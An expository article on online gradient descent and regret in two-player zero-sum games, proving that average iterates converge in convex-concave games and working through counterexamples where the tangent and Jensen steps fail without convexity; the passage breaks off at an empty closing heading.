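# Why averaging-based convergence guarantees for online gradient descent fail outside convex-concave games

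## Zero-sum games, online gradient descent and regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other player's gain. Poker is an example, as are many problems in machine learning. Player x picks a strategy x from a set X, player y picks a strategy y from a set Y, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Player x tries to minimize the payoff f(x, y), and player y tries to maximize it.

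A common way to solve such a game numerically is to start both players at arbitrary strategies and have each repeatedly adjust its strategy by following the slope of the payoff in its own favour. For some payoffs, the strategies circle forever while their running averages converge to a solution. Whether the averages are guaranteed to converge to a solution depends on the curvature of f.

### Payoffs and equilibria

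A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. A concave function is like an upside-down bowl, and a straight line is both convex and concave. A payoff is convex-concave if it is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. Its graph looks like a horse's saddle, curving up towards the head and tail and down towards the stirrups. The lecture notes by Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues (2018), *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics*, plot x² − y² + xy as an example, next to x² + y², which is not convex-concave because it is convex rather than concave in y. A payoff is called nonconvex-nonconcave if we assume neither convexity in x nor concavity in y, so some payoffs in this class may still behave well.

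An equilibrium, also called a Nash equilibrium or a saddle point, is a pair (x, y) at which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap:

    gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′)  −  min over x′ of f(x′, y)

The maximum is the worst that can happen to player x if the opponent knows x in advance, and the minimum is the worst that can happen to player y. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains why comparing f(x, y) with its value at equilibrium is not enough, because the difference can be zero at pairs that are far from a solution. For example, if f(x, y) = xy and both strategies lie between −1 and 1, the equilibrium is (0, 0), with payoff 0. The pair (0, 1) also has payoff 0, but its duality gap is 1, because player x could lower the payoff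 to −1 by moving to −1.

If f is continuous and convex-concave, and X and Y are convex, closed and bounded, an equilibrium always exists. If f is not convex-concave, an equilibrium may not exist. Orabona's example is f(x, y) = (x − y)² on the interval from −1 to 1. Player x wants to match player y, and player y wants to move away from x, so at every pair at least one of them would gain by moving. The duality gap of a pair (x, y) is (1 + |x|)², which is never below 1. In larger nonconvex-nonconcave games, it is not obvious by inspection whether an equilibrium exists, and Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022) point out in *STay-ON-the-Ridge* that deciding this is NP-hard.

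So far each player has committed to a single strategy, called a pure strategy. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means drawing a strategy at random from a probability distribution. The matching game above has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where player y tosses a fair coin between −1 and 1 and player x plays 0. Against the coin toss, the expected payoff is x² + 1, which player x minimises by playing 0. Against x = 0, the payoff is y², which player y maximises by playing −1 or 1, so neither player gains by switching.

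In games with finitely many actions, such as rock-paper-scissors, a mixed strategy is a vector of probabilities. If the players' mixed strategies are x and y and the payoff matrix is M, the expected payoff is xᵀMy. This is linear in each player's vector and therefore convex-concave, so the classical theory applies.

Outside convex-concave games, a weaker notion than equilibrium becomes important. A first-order stationary point is a pair at which neither player has a feasible direction that improves its payoff to first order, that is, judging by the slope alone. In a convex-concave game this is the same as an equilibrium, but in general it is not. With f(x, y) = y² − x² and both variables between −1 and 1, both slopes vanish at (0, 0), yet each player would gain by moving either way, and the duality gap there is 2, the largest in the game. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many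 Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) use a version that allows a first-order improvement of up to ε. They stress that this is a weak requirement, since the standard local notions of a solution all imply it.

### Online gradient descent and regret

Online gradient descent is a rule for one player who faces a new loss in every round. The player steps against the gradient of the current loss and, if the step leaves the allowed set, moves back to the nearest allowed point, an operation called projection. In a zero-sum game player x's loss in round t is f(x, yₜ), as a function of x, and player y's loss is −f(xₜ, y). When both players follow the rule with step size η, the result is gradient descent-ascent:

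    xₜ₊₁ = project onto X:  xₜ − η · (gradient of f in x at (xₜ, yₜ))
    yₜ₊₁ = project onto Y:  yₜ + η · (gradient of f in y at (xₜ, yₜ))

The signs differ because player y climbs. A first-order stationary point is a pair that these two lines leave where it is.

A player's regret over T rounds is their total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, with the opponent's moves unchanged. For example, in the earlier game f(x, y) = xy with strategies between −1 and 1, suppose player x starts at 0 and uses online gradient descent with step size 1/2, while player y plays 1, 1 and −1 over three rounds. Player x's gradient in each round is y's move in that round, so x plays 0, −1/2 and −1.

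| Round | y plays | x plays | Loss of x | Loss had x played −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1/2 | −1 |

Player x's total loss was 1/2. The best fixed strategy, −1, would have given a total loss of −1, so x's regret is 3/2. Player y gained 1/2 in total and would have gained 3/2 by always playing −1, so y's regret is 1.

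Regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy in hindsight because no learner could match the best sequence of strategies. The 2018 notes by Daskalakis and colleagues give an example in which the strategy lies between 0 and 1 and a coin toss decides in each round whether the loss is x or 1 − x. Every learner loses 1/2 per round on average, while the best sequence in hindsight loses nothing. Regret against the best fixed strategy can grow more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero. An algorithm that achieves this is called a no-regret algorithm.

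Not every sensible rule achieves sublinear regret. Orabona gives the example of a player who always picks the action that would have been best so far. After a small perturbation in the first round, losses that alternate between x and −x send this player to the wrong end of the interval every time, and the regret is at least T − 3/2. Online gradient descent avoids this by taking small steps, provided the losses are convex and their gradients bounded. The 2018 tutorial *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning*, by Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, credits the method to Zinkevich and the definition of regret to Hannan. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) uses the older idea of solving a game by having a no-regret learner play it repeatedly, and traces its version, in which the opponent always gives the best response, to Freund and Schapire (1999).

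The linearised regret replaces each loss with its slope, summing over rounds the gradient times the difference between the strategy played and the comparison strategy. In the table the loss is linear in x, so both regrets equal 1 · (0 + 1) + 1 · (−1/2 + 1) − 1 · (−1 + 1) = 3/2. For convex losses, the ordinary regret never exceeds the linearised one. Online gradient descent keeps the linearised regret small whether or not the losses are convex, as long as the gradients and the set of strategies are bounded. But when the losses are not convex, the ordinary regret can be large even if the linearised regret is small.

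### Last iterate, average iterate, mixture of iterates

After T rounds, player x has a list of strategies x₁, x₂, …, x_T, called iterates, and must return an answer. There are three candidates, which people often confuse.

The last iterate is x_T, the strategy from the final round. The average iterate is the arithmetic mean (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T)/T, a single strategy that the player may never have used. The mixture of iterates is a probability distribution over x₁, …, x_T, so the player keeps the whole list and picks one strategy from it at random for each move.

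Orabona runs online gradient descent for both players on f(x, y) = (x − 5)(y − 5), with strategies between −10 and 10, step size 1/√t and a start at (0, 0). The only equilibrium is (5, 5). The first update takes the pair to (5, −5). The second would take x to about 12, but projection brings it back to 10. From there the strategies keep moving around the equilibrium and never converge to it, but their running averages do.

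In that game, the mixture is as good as the average because the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so averaging the strategies gives the same result as averaging the payoffs. This fails in the matching game, where player x minimizes (x − y)² and player y maximizes it. Suppose y has played −1, 1, −1, 1. If y then plays the last iterate, 1, x can also play 1 and hold the payoff to 0. If y plays the average iterate, 0, x can hold the payoff to 0 by playing 0. If y plays the mixture, choosing −1 or 1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is x² + 1, which is at least 1 whatever x plays.

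Jensen's inequality tells us which way the mean and the mixture can differ. For a convex function g and any points x₁, …, x_T, the value at the mean is at most the mean of the values:

    g( (x₁ + … + x_T)/T )  ≤  ( g(x₁) + … + g(x_T) )/T

For g(x) = x² and the points 1 and 3, the square of the mean is 4 and the mean of the squares is 5, consistent with Jensen's inequality. The difference between the two sides, here 1, is the Jensen gap. For x² and any two points a and b, the gap is (a − b)²/4, so it grows as the points move apart and is zero only when they are equal. The inequality reverses for concave functions. For a function that is neither convex nor concave, it can hold in either direction. With x³ at the points 0 and 1, the cube of the mean is 1/8, which is less than the mean of the cubes, 1/2. At −1 and 0, the cube of the mean is −1/8, which is greater than the mean of the cubes,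 −1/2.

In a game, convexity in x means that, against any fixed y, player x does at least as well with the average iterate as with the mixture of iterates. Concavity in y means the same for player y. The proof that averages converge in convex-concave games needs these two properties as well as small regret. In the three-round game, the average strategies are −1/2 for x and 1/3 for y, and their duality gap is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. This equals the sum of the two regrets divided by the number of rounds, (3/2 + 1)/3.

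### Games between neural networks

Bernasconi and colleagues observe that in most practical applications the payoff is neither convex in x nor concave in y. The reason is usually that a player uses a neural network. The player then chooses the network's weights, often millions of numbers, rather than choosing its behaviour directly, and the network turns the weights into behaviour through multiplications and nonlinear functions. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. The squared error on that input, (ab − 1)², is convex in the output ab but not in the weights, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero error while their mean (0, 0) has an error of 1.

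The best-known source of such games is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator network turns random noise z into artificial data, say pictures of faces, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that a given item is real. Write x for the generator's weights and y for the discriminator's. The payoff, which *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) sets out in full, is then

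    f(x, y) = mean over real items s of log D(s; y)  +  mean over noise z of log(1 − D(G(z; x); y))

where G is the generator and D the discriminator. Player y raises f by telling real from artificial, and player x lowers it by fooling the discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, includes an analysis in which the generator ends up reproducing the real data, but the analysis assumes networks with enough capacity to represent any function, and so treats the players as choosing functions. Training adjusts weights. In the weights, as the 2018 notes by Daskalakis and colleagues point out, a typical GAN payoff is not convex-concave. It may have many local saddle points, pairs at which neither player gains by a small change of strategy, or it may have none at all.

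Adversarial training defends a network against small, often invisible changes to an input that make the network misclassify it. Player x is again a vector of weights, and player y chooses the changes to the inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), training first searches for the most damaging change to each input and then updates the weights on the altered inputs, so the players move in turn, whereas in gradient descent-ascent they move simultaneously. Moving in turn does not make the payoff convex-concave. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) treats the problem as non-convex and non-concave, and replaces player y's part with a concave approximation.

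Nonconvex payoffs also arise in self-play, where networks learn a game by playing against each other. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) lists Go, Texas Hold'em poker and StarCraft II among the well-known successes of deep learning in games, and adds robust reinforcement learning and debates between language models as further settings with a zero-sum structure. Poker has a finite list of actions, and its payoff is convex-concave when strategies are expressed as probabilities. But a strategy in a game with several moves is a complete plan covering every situation that might arise, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. In Orabona's smallest example, the second player answers one of two opening moves with one of two replies, which already makes four plans. For a game the size of poker, a table of probabilities over plans is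 impractical, so a network has to replace it.

Training two networks against each other for T rounds produces T weight vectors for each player, and averaging each player's vectors takes little compute. In a convex-concave game, the duality gap of that average has a bound that shrinks as T grows. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues remark that the argument "critically uses Jensen's inequality", which does not apply when the payoff is neither convex in one player's weights nor concave in the other's. This leaves open whether the average of the strategies played has any guarantee in such a game.

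## Proving that the average converges in a convex-concave game

The proof that the average of the strategies played converges in a convex-concave game has four steps. Two rely on convexity, and the other two work for any zero-sum payoff with bounded gradients.

Suppose f is differentiable and convex-concave, and each player's set of strategies is convex, closed and bounded. Both players run online gradient descent for T rounds with a fixed step size η. For each player, D is the largest distance between two allowed strategies, and G is the maximum length of the gradient. The argument below is Orabona's and works for any two algorithms with small regret.

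### Step 1: Bound the linearised regret

Take player x, and let u be any fixed strategy to compare against. Write gₜ for the gradient of player x's loss at xₜ, and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. A gradient step moves xₜ to xₜ − ηgₜ, and expanding the square gives the new distance from u:

    ‖xₜ − ηgₜ − u‖²  =  ‖xₜ − u‖²  −  2η gₜ·(xₜ − u)  +  η²‖gₜ‖²

Projecting onto a convex set never takes a point further from any member of the set, so ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² is at most the right-hand side. Rearranging,

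    gₜ·(xₜ − u)  ≤  ( ‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ) / (2η)  +  η‖gₜ‖²/2

The left-hand side is what round t adds to the linearised regret. If player x does much worse than u in some round, by this measure, the update must bring x closer to u, and x can only come closer so many times. When we sum over all rounds, each distance cancels against the next one, leaving

    linearised regret  ≤  D²/(2η)  +  ηG²T/2

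A larger step size shrinks the first term and increases the second. The bound is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG√T. With D = G = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 100, or 0.01 per round. A player who does not know T in advance can use D/(G√t) in round t, which makes the bound worse only by a constant factor. No algorithm can improve on DG√T by more than a constant factor against arbitrary losses.

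This step uses the convexity of the set for the projection, but not the convexity of the losses. It involves only gradients and distances, not loss values.

### Step 2: Turn the linearised regret into regret (first use of convexity)

The tangent to a convex function at any point lies on or below its graph. If ℓ is player x's loss in round t, then for every u

    ℓ(u)  ≥  ℓ(xₜ) + gₜ·(u − xₜ),    so    ℓ(xₜ) − ℓ(u)  ≤  gₜ·(xₜ − u)

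Summed over rounds, the regret is at most the linearised regret, and therefore at most DG√T. The first bound can be loose. With the loss x², playing 1 instead of 0 adds 1 to the loss, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the linearised increase is 2. The same argument works for player y, whose loss −f(xₜ, y) is convex in y because f is concave in y.

Orabona also proves that, conversely, a function with such a supporting line at every point of a convex set is convex there. So if a loss is not convex, the inequality fails for at least one point and some comparison strategy.

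### Step 3: Add the two regrets

Let u be a comparison strategy for player x and v one for player y. Their regrets are

    Rₓ(u)  =  Σ f(xₜ, yₜ)  −  Σ f(u, yₜ)
    R_y(v)  =  Σ f(xₜ, v)  −  Σ f(xₜ, yₜ)

where each sum runs over the T rounds. Adding them gives

    Rₓ(u) + R_y(v)  =  Σ f(xₜ, v)  −  Σ f(u, yₜ)

The payoffs the players actually received cancel because one player's loss is the other's gain. This holds for any zero-sum payoff, whatever its curvature. The remaining terms compare how well v would have done against player x's strategies with how well u would have done against player y's.

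### Step 4: Apply Jensen's inequality once for each player (second use of convexity)

Write x̄ and ȳ for the average iterates. Since f is convex in x and concave in y,

    f(x̄, v)  ≤  (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, v)        and        f(u, ȳ)  ≥  (1/T) Σ f(u, yₜ)

Subtracting the second from the first and using step 3,

    f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ)  ≤  ( Rₓ(u) + R_y(v) ) / T

This holds for every u and v. In particular, it holds when v is player y's best reply to x̄ and u is player x's best reply to ȳ, and then the left-hand side is the duality gap. Hence

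    gap(x̄, ȳ)  ≤  (sum of the two regrets)/T  ≤  (DₓGₓ + D_yG_y)/√T

where the subscripts say whose D and G they are. The best replies depend on the averages, which nobody knows until the last round is over. That does no harm, because regret compares the player with every fixed strategy in hindsight.

Player y's regret bound limits how well any strategy can do against player x's average, x̄. If some strategy v did very well against x̄, then by Jensen's inequality it would have done at least as well, on average, against the strategies player x actually used. Player y would then have a large regret for not having played v all along, which contradicts the bound.

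The proof uses convexity in x to bound player x's regret in step 2 and to replace player x's list of strategies with x̄ in step 4. It uses concavity in y in the same two ways for player y. When f is linear in each player's strategy, both inequalities become equalities. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove that in games with a payoff matrix the duality gap of the average is exactly the summed regret divided by T.

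The proof has a well-known by-product. For any payoff, the duality gap of any pair is at least

    min over x of max over y of f(x, y)  −  max over y of min over x of f(x, y)

and this difference is never negative. If the averages have a gap that tends to zero, the difference must be zero, so the order of min and max does not matter. Orabona proves a version of the minimax theorem this way. In the matching game (x − y)² the difference is 1, which is why the gap there never falls below 1.

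The proof does not depend on how a player keeps its regret small, so other algorithms can replace gradient descent. If one player computes a best reply to the other's current strategy in every round, its regret is at most zero, and only the other player's regret remains in the bound. The players may also move in turn, as in adversarial training, with y responding to x's updated strategy. The payoffs in step 3 then no longer cancel exactly, and the bound gains an extra term, the sum of f(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) − f(xₜ, yₜ) divided by T. When player x's losses are linear, gradient steps make this term zero or negative, so moving in turn does not loosen the bound.

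### Working through f(x, y) = xy

The only equilibrium of f(x, y) = xy is (0, 0). If the players can choose any numbers, gradient descent-ascent is

    xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η yₜ
    yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η xₜ

Squaring and adding these, the cross terms −2ηxₜyₜ and +2ηxₜyₜ cancel, which leaves

    xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁²  =  (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²)

So the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) in every round, and the strategies spiral outwards no matter how small the step is. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that gradient descent diverges in the same way when x and y are vectors and the payoff is their inner product.

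The averages behave differently. The second update can be written as ηxₜ = yₜ₊₁ − yₜ. Summing over T rounds, and doing the same with the first update,

    x̄  =  (y_T₊₁ − y₁)/(ηT)        and        ȳ  =  (x₁ − x_T₊₁)/(ηT)

The average of x is the net change in y divided by ηT. No matter how many times the strategies circle, their net change is at most the width of the spiral, while ηT keeps growing.

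Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium a little over one and a half times in 100 rounds. To measure the duality gap, we restrict each strategy to [−2, 2], which makes the gap of (x, y) equal to 2(|x| + |y|). The spiral stays inside these limits for all 100 rounds, so projection has no effect.

| | x | y | Distance from (0, 0) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
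| After 100 updates | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 | 4.51 |
| Average of the 100 strategies played | −0.085 | 0.241 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The final pair is worse than the starting point, and the average is much better than either.

The gap of 0.65 is the sum of the players' regrets divided by the 100 rounds. Player x's total loss was −0.96, and always playing −2 would have given −48.18, so x's regret is 47.22. Player y's total loss was 0.96, and always playing −2 would have given −16.97, so y's regret is 17.93. The 0.96 cancels when we add the regrets, leaving 65.15, or 0.65 per round. The general bound is looser. With D = 4 and G = 2, step 1 bounds each player's regret by 80 + 20 = 100, which guarantees only that the gap is at most 2.

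We chose the step size of 0.1 because it equals 1/√100. If η = 1/√T, the spiral grows over the run by a factor close to √e, about 1.65, however large T is. The average is then at most about 2.65/√T from the equilibrium. With 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, the last iterate is 1.65 from the equilibrium and the average is 0.009 from it.

If we instead keep η at 0.1 and play 1,000 rounds, the last iterate is about 145 from the equilibrium and the average is about 1.44 from it, which is farther than the starting point. The theorem does not apply because the gradients grow as the iterates spiral outward, so there is no finite G. Projecting onto a bounded set stops this growth, but with a fixed step size the bound still levels off at ηG² if both players have the same G. For the bound to go to zero, the step size has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

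### When the strategies themselves settle down

Whether the strategies circle depends on details that the averaging proof doesn't use. If the players take turns updating in the game xy, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so for small steps the pair moves around an ellipse forever. Adding curvature can bring the last strategies closer to the equilibrium than their average, even though the game is still convex-concave. With the payoff x²/2 + xy − y²/2, simultaneous updates shrink the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of √((1 − η)² + η²) per round. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the pair is about 0.00005 from the equilibrium after 100 rounds, while the average is 0.07 away because it still includes the early strategies.

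Cycling is common, though. *Training GANs with Optimism* describes a very simple GAN whose data come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The generator adds its weights to random noise, so it only has to learn the mean, and the discriminator is linear. The payoff is linear in each player's weights, as in xy. In simulations, the weights followed a cycle whose average was the true mean. Adding momentum, penalising large gradients or training the discriminator several times per round made the cycle narrower but did not remove it.

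Online gradient descent belongs to mirror descent, a family of no-regret algorithms that measure distance in different ways. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) note in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* that these algorithms are known for strategies that recur or even move chaotically. Small regret doesn't rule this out, because it limits a player's total loss but not how much the strategy moves.

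### Where the idea came from

Averaging in games predates online gradient descent by half a century. George Brown proposed fictitious play in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation. In each round, both players choose the best reply to how often the opponent has used each action so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this converges, on average, in zero-sum games with finitely many actions. She could not have relied on a regret bound like the one in step 1, because fictitious play always picks the action that would have been best so far, and the regret of that rule can grow in proportion to T.

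Convergence can also be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks like 1/√t. In his lecture slides *Topics in Deployable ML*, Daskalakis recounts that he and Pan disproved this in 2014 with games where convergence is exponentially slow. With n actions per player, the error can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). At that rate, with ten actions, cutting the error to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds.

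Freund and Schapire (1999) based the argument on regret. Tsuchiya (2025) gives the modern form of their theorem in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*. Whatever algorithms the players use, neither can gain more than the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds, T, by deviating from the pair of average strategies. Freund and Schapire studied games with a payoff matrix, so convexity did not appear explicitly in their argument.

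The convex version needed step 2, which replaces a convex loss with a linear one. Orabona credits that idea to Gordon's work, also from 1999. In 2003, Zinkevich added projected gradient descent with a changing step size, along with the name "online convex optimization".

The regret bound depends on the algorithm. In a matrix game with m actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, D is √2 and G can be as large as √m, so gradient descent has regret at most √(2mT). The Hedge algorithm, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its past success, has a bound proportional to √(T log m). With a million actions, √(2m) is about 1,400 and √(log m) is under 4. Steps 2 to 4 are the same for both algorithms.

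### How fast averages and last iterates converge

For gradient descent-ascent, the average has a duality gap of order 1/√T, and the last iterate may not converge at all. Other algorithms do better if the payoff is smooth, meaning that its gradients change gradually. One is extragradient, which takes a trial step and then updates using the gradient it finds there. Earlier work had shown that its average converges at a rate of 1/T. In *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate in Smooth Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) proved that its last iterate converges at a rate of 1/√T, and that this rate cannot be improved. Ignoring constants, reaching a duality gap of 0.01 takes 100 rounds for the average and 10,000 for the last iterate.

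Simple payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, such as xy, make the last iterate converge slowly. The lower bound covers algorithms that apply the same linear update in every round. Averaging would contradict the bound if it were covered, but it is excluded because a running average gives the newest strategy a weight of 1/t, which changes every round.

The difference between the average and the last iterate can be even larger. Optimistic multiplicative weights is a version of Hedge that counts the most recent payoff twice. In matrix games, its average converges at a rate of (log d)/T, where d is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, but its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly.

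| Algorithm used by both players | Payoff | Average iterate | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | Convex-concave | 1/√T | May cycle or diverge |
| Extragradient | Smooth convex-concave | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Matrix game | (log d)/T | Arbitrarily slow |

Cai and colleagues list several algorithms whose last iterate reaches the 1/T rate by pulling each strategy back towards the starting point, and no algorithm that uses only gradients can beat that rate in general. The advantage of averaging is that it works with any two no-regret algorithms and the proof fits on a page, while proofs for last iterates are usually specific to one algorithm.

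*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) mentions two drawbacks of averaging, the extra computation and memory it requires and the lasting influence of poor early strategies. For a single vector, the extra computation and memory are small, since a player can update a running average using only the previous average and the new strategy. The influence of early strategies slowed the average in the example with added curvature.

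### Playing the average itself

Since the average converges, a player could play it in every round so that it is also the last iterate, but this would change the other player's feedback. If player y plays its average, player x receives the gradient at ȳₜ, whereas x's learning algorithm needs the gradient at yₜ, the strategy that y's algorithm proposed.

Cai and colleagues solved this for payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy. Each player runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm in private. In round t the algorithm proposes a strategy, and the player plays the average of all the proposals so far. If the payoff is linear, the gradient the player sees is the average of the gradients at the opponent's first t proposals. The player can therefore recover the newest one:

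    gradient at the newest proposal  =  t × (gradient seen now)  −  (t − 1) × (gradient seen in the previous round)

The player passes this to the private algorithm, which gets the same feedback as if both players had played their proposals. By induction, it makes the same proposals as the original algorithm in every round, so the strategies the players actually play are the running averages of those proposals.

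For example, suppose the payoff is xy and player y's first two proposals are 1 and −1/2. Player y plays their running averages, 1 and 1/4, so player x sees gradients of 1 and 1/4. From these, player x computes 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2, which is the gradient at y's second proposal.

If the payoff is instead −xy², with x between 0 and 1, it is linear in x and concave in y, so the game is still convex-concave and the averaging theorem still holds. Player x's gradient is −y². At the proposals it would be −1 and −1/4, but at the averages it is −1 and −1/16. Player x would compute the second proposal's gradient as 2 × (−1/16) + 1 = 7/8, which has the wrong sign. Cai and colleagues state that the method does not extend to general convex-concave payoffs.

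Applying the method to optimistic multiplicative weights turns an algorithm whose last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly into one whose last iterate converges at a rate of (log d)/T. This guarantee holds in every round. A guarantee for one chosen round would be trivial, since players could play normally until that round and then switch to the average. The recovery works only if both players use the method. If the opponent does not, a player can notice that its regret is growing too fast and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm.

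Tsuchiya later improved the rate for players who know how many actions the opponent has, replacing log d with roughly √(log m · log n), where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. He also proved lower bounds showing that this approach's dependence on m, n and T cannot be improved.

### The same proof for monotone operators

Many papers state the result in terms of monotone operators, without mentioning convexity. They put both players' strategies into one vector z = (x, y) and define F(z) as the gradient of f in x followed by minus the gradient of f in y, so that gradient descent-ascent becomes a single rule: step against F(z) and project. The operator F is monotone if (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0 for all z and z′. Step 1 bounds the sum of F(zₜ)·(zₜ − w) for any fixed w. If F is monotone, replacing F(zₜ) by F(w) cannot increase the sum. Since F(w) is the same in every round, the new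 sum equals T F(w)·(z̄ − w), where z̄ is the average of the zₜ, so F(w)·(z̄ − w) is at most the bound divided by T. If this quantity is at most zero for every w and F is continuous, z̄ is an equilibrium. This argument does not use Jensen's inequality, but for a zero-sum game, assuming that F is monotone is equivalent to assuming that f is convex-concave. Golowich and colleagues recall that F is monotone whenever f is convex-concave. Conversely, if F is monotone, take two points with the same y. Monotonicity implies that the slope of f in x never decreases as x moves in a straight line from one point to the other, so f is convex in x. Applying the same argument to two points with the same x shows that f is concave in y.

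## Finding the step that fails when convexity is missing

Without convexity, the bound on the linearised regret (step 1) and the cancellation of payoffs (step 3) still hold, but the tangent inequality (step 2) and Jensen's inequality (step 4) can fail. Either can fail while the other holds, and one small game shows both.

### A game where only player x lacks convexity

Let f(x, y) = −(x − y)², with both strategies between −1 and 1. Player x minimises f and so wants to be far from y, while player y wants to match x. This is the earlier matching game with the roles swapped, and Daskalakis and colleagues use it as an example of a game without an equilibrium. Player y can raise f to 0 against any x, and player x can lower f to −(1 + |y|)² against a given y. The duality gap is therefore (1 + |y|)², which is always at least 1.

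The payoff is concave in y, as the averaging theorem requires, but it is also concave in x, where the theorem requires convexity. The failures below therefore come only from player x's side.

### Small linearised regret, large regret

Gradient descent-ascent on this payoff is

    xₜ₊₁ = project:  xₜ + 2η(xₜ − yₜ)
    yₜ₊₁ = project:  yₜ + 2η(xₜ − yₜ)

Both players move by the same amount in the same direction, x to get away from y and y to catch up. Starting from (0.5, 0) with η = 0.1, each strategy rises by 0.1 per round until x reaches the end of its interval at 1. Player y then closes a fifth of the remaining distance each round.

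| Round | x | y | Loss of x | Loss had x played −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.795 | −0.042 | −3.22 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.978 | −0.0005 | −3.91 |
| Total over 100 rounds | | | −1.94 | −377.99 |

Player x's regret over 100 rounds is 376.05, or 3.76 per round. Over 1,000 rounds it is 3.98 per round, and it tends to 4, the largest regret per round this payoff allows. Player y's total regret is about 1.4.

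The linearised regret stays below its bound even as the regret grows. With D = 2, G = 4 and η = 0.1, step 1 guarantees that the linearised regret is at most 100 after 100 rounds. Its actual value is 1.5 against the comparison strategy 1 and −18.5 against −1, the strategy that x should have played. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, so each further round adds 4 to the regret but nothing to the linearised regret.

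The proof fails at step 2. When y plays 1, player x's loss is −(x − 1)². Its tangent at x = 1 is the horizontal line at 0, and the graph falls below that line, down to −4 at x = −1. A flat tangent would mark the best strategy if the loss were convex, but here it marks the worst one. Gradient descent stops there because its updates depend only on the slope, which is zero.

Smaller steps do not help. With η = 1/√T, player x needs about √T/2 rounds to reach 1, and y's approach also takes on the order of √T rounds, so the regret is still near 4 in almost all of the T rounds.

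### Zero regret, bad average

Let x alternate between 1 and −1 over an even number of rounds, while y stays at 0. Gradient descent-ascent would not produce this sequence, because y would follow x. But steps 3 and 4 are supposed to work for any sequence of strategies with small regret, so we can still use it to test them.

Player x's loss is −1 in every round, and no strategy does better against y = 0. Player y's loss is 1 in every round. If y had played v throughout, its average loss would have been 1 + v², which is no better. Both regrets are therefore zero, and the linearised regrets are at most zero, so steps 1 to 3 hold.

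The average strategies are (0, 0), whose duality gap is 1. Step 4 fails for the comparison strategy v = 0 because it needs f(x̄, 0) to be at most the mean of f(xₜ, 0), but f(x̄, 0) is 0 and the mean is −1. Player x stayed away from y by playing the two ends of the interval, but the average of the two ends is y's position. Choosing between the ends at random would have kept the payoff at −1, and this mixed strategy forms an equilibrium with y = 0.

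The table splits the duality gap of the average into its parts for both sequences.

| | Drift to (1, 1), 100 rounds | x alternates, y stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of x per round | 3.76 | 0 |
| Regret of y per round | 0.01 | 0 |
| Added by averaging x's strategies | 0.005 | 1 |
| Removed by averaging y's strategies | 0.04 | 0 |
| Duality gap of the average | 3.74 | 1 |

Averaging y's strategies can only lower the gap, because f is concave in y. Step 2 causes almost all of the damage in the drift, and step 4 causes all of it in the alternating sequence.

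Both failures also occur in games that have equilibria, so they do not depend on the game lacking one. Let f(x, y) = (x² − 1)², which does not depend on y. Every pair with x = 1 or x = −1 is an equilibrium. If x alternates between 1 and −1, its regret is zero, but its average is 0, where the duality gap is 1. If online gradient descent starts at x = 0, the gradient there is zero, so x never moves and its regret grows by 1 every round.

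### How the literature describes the failure

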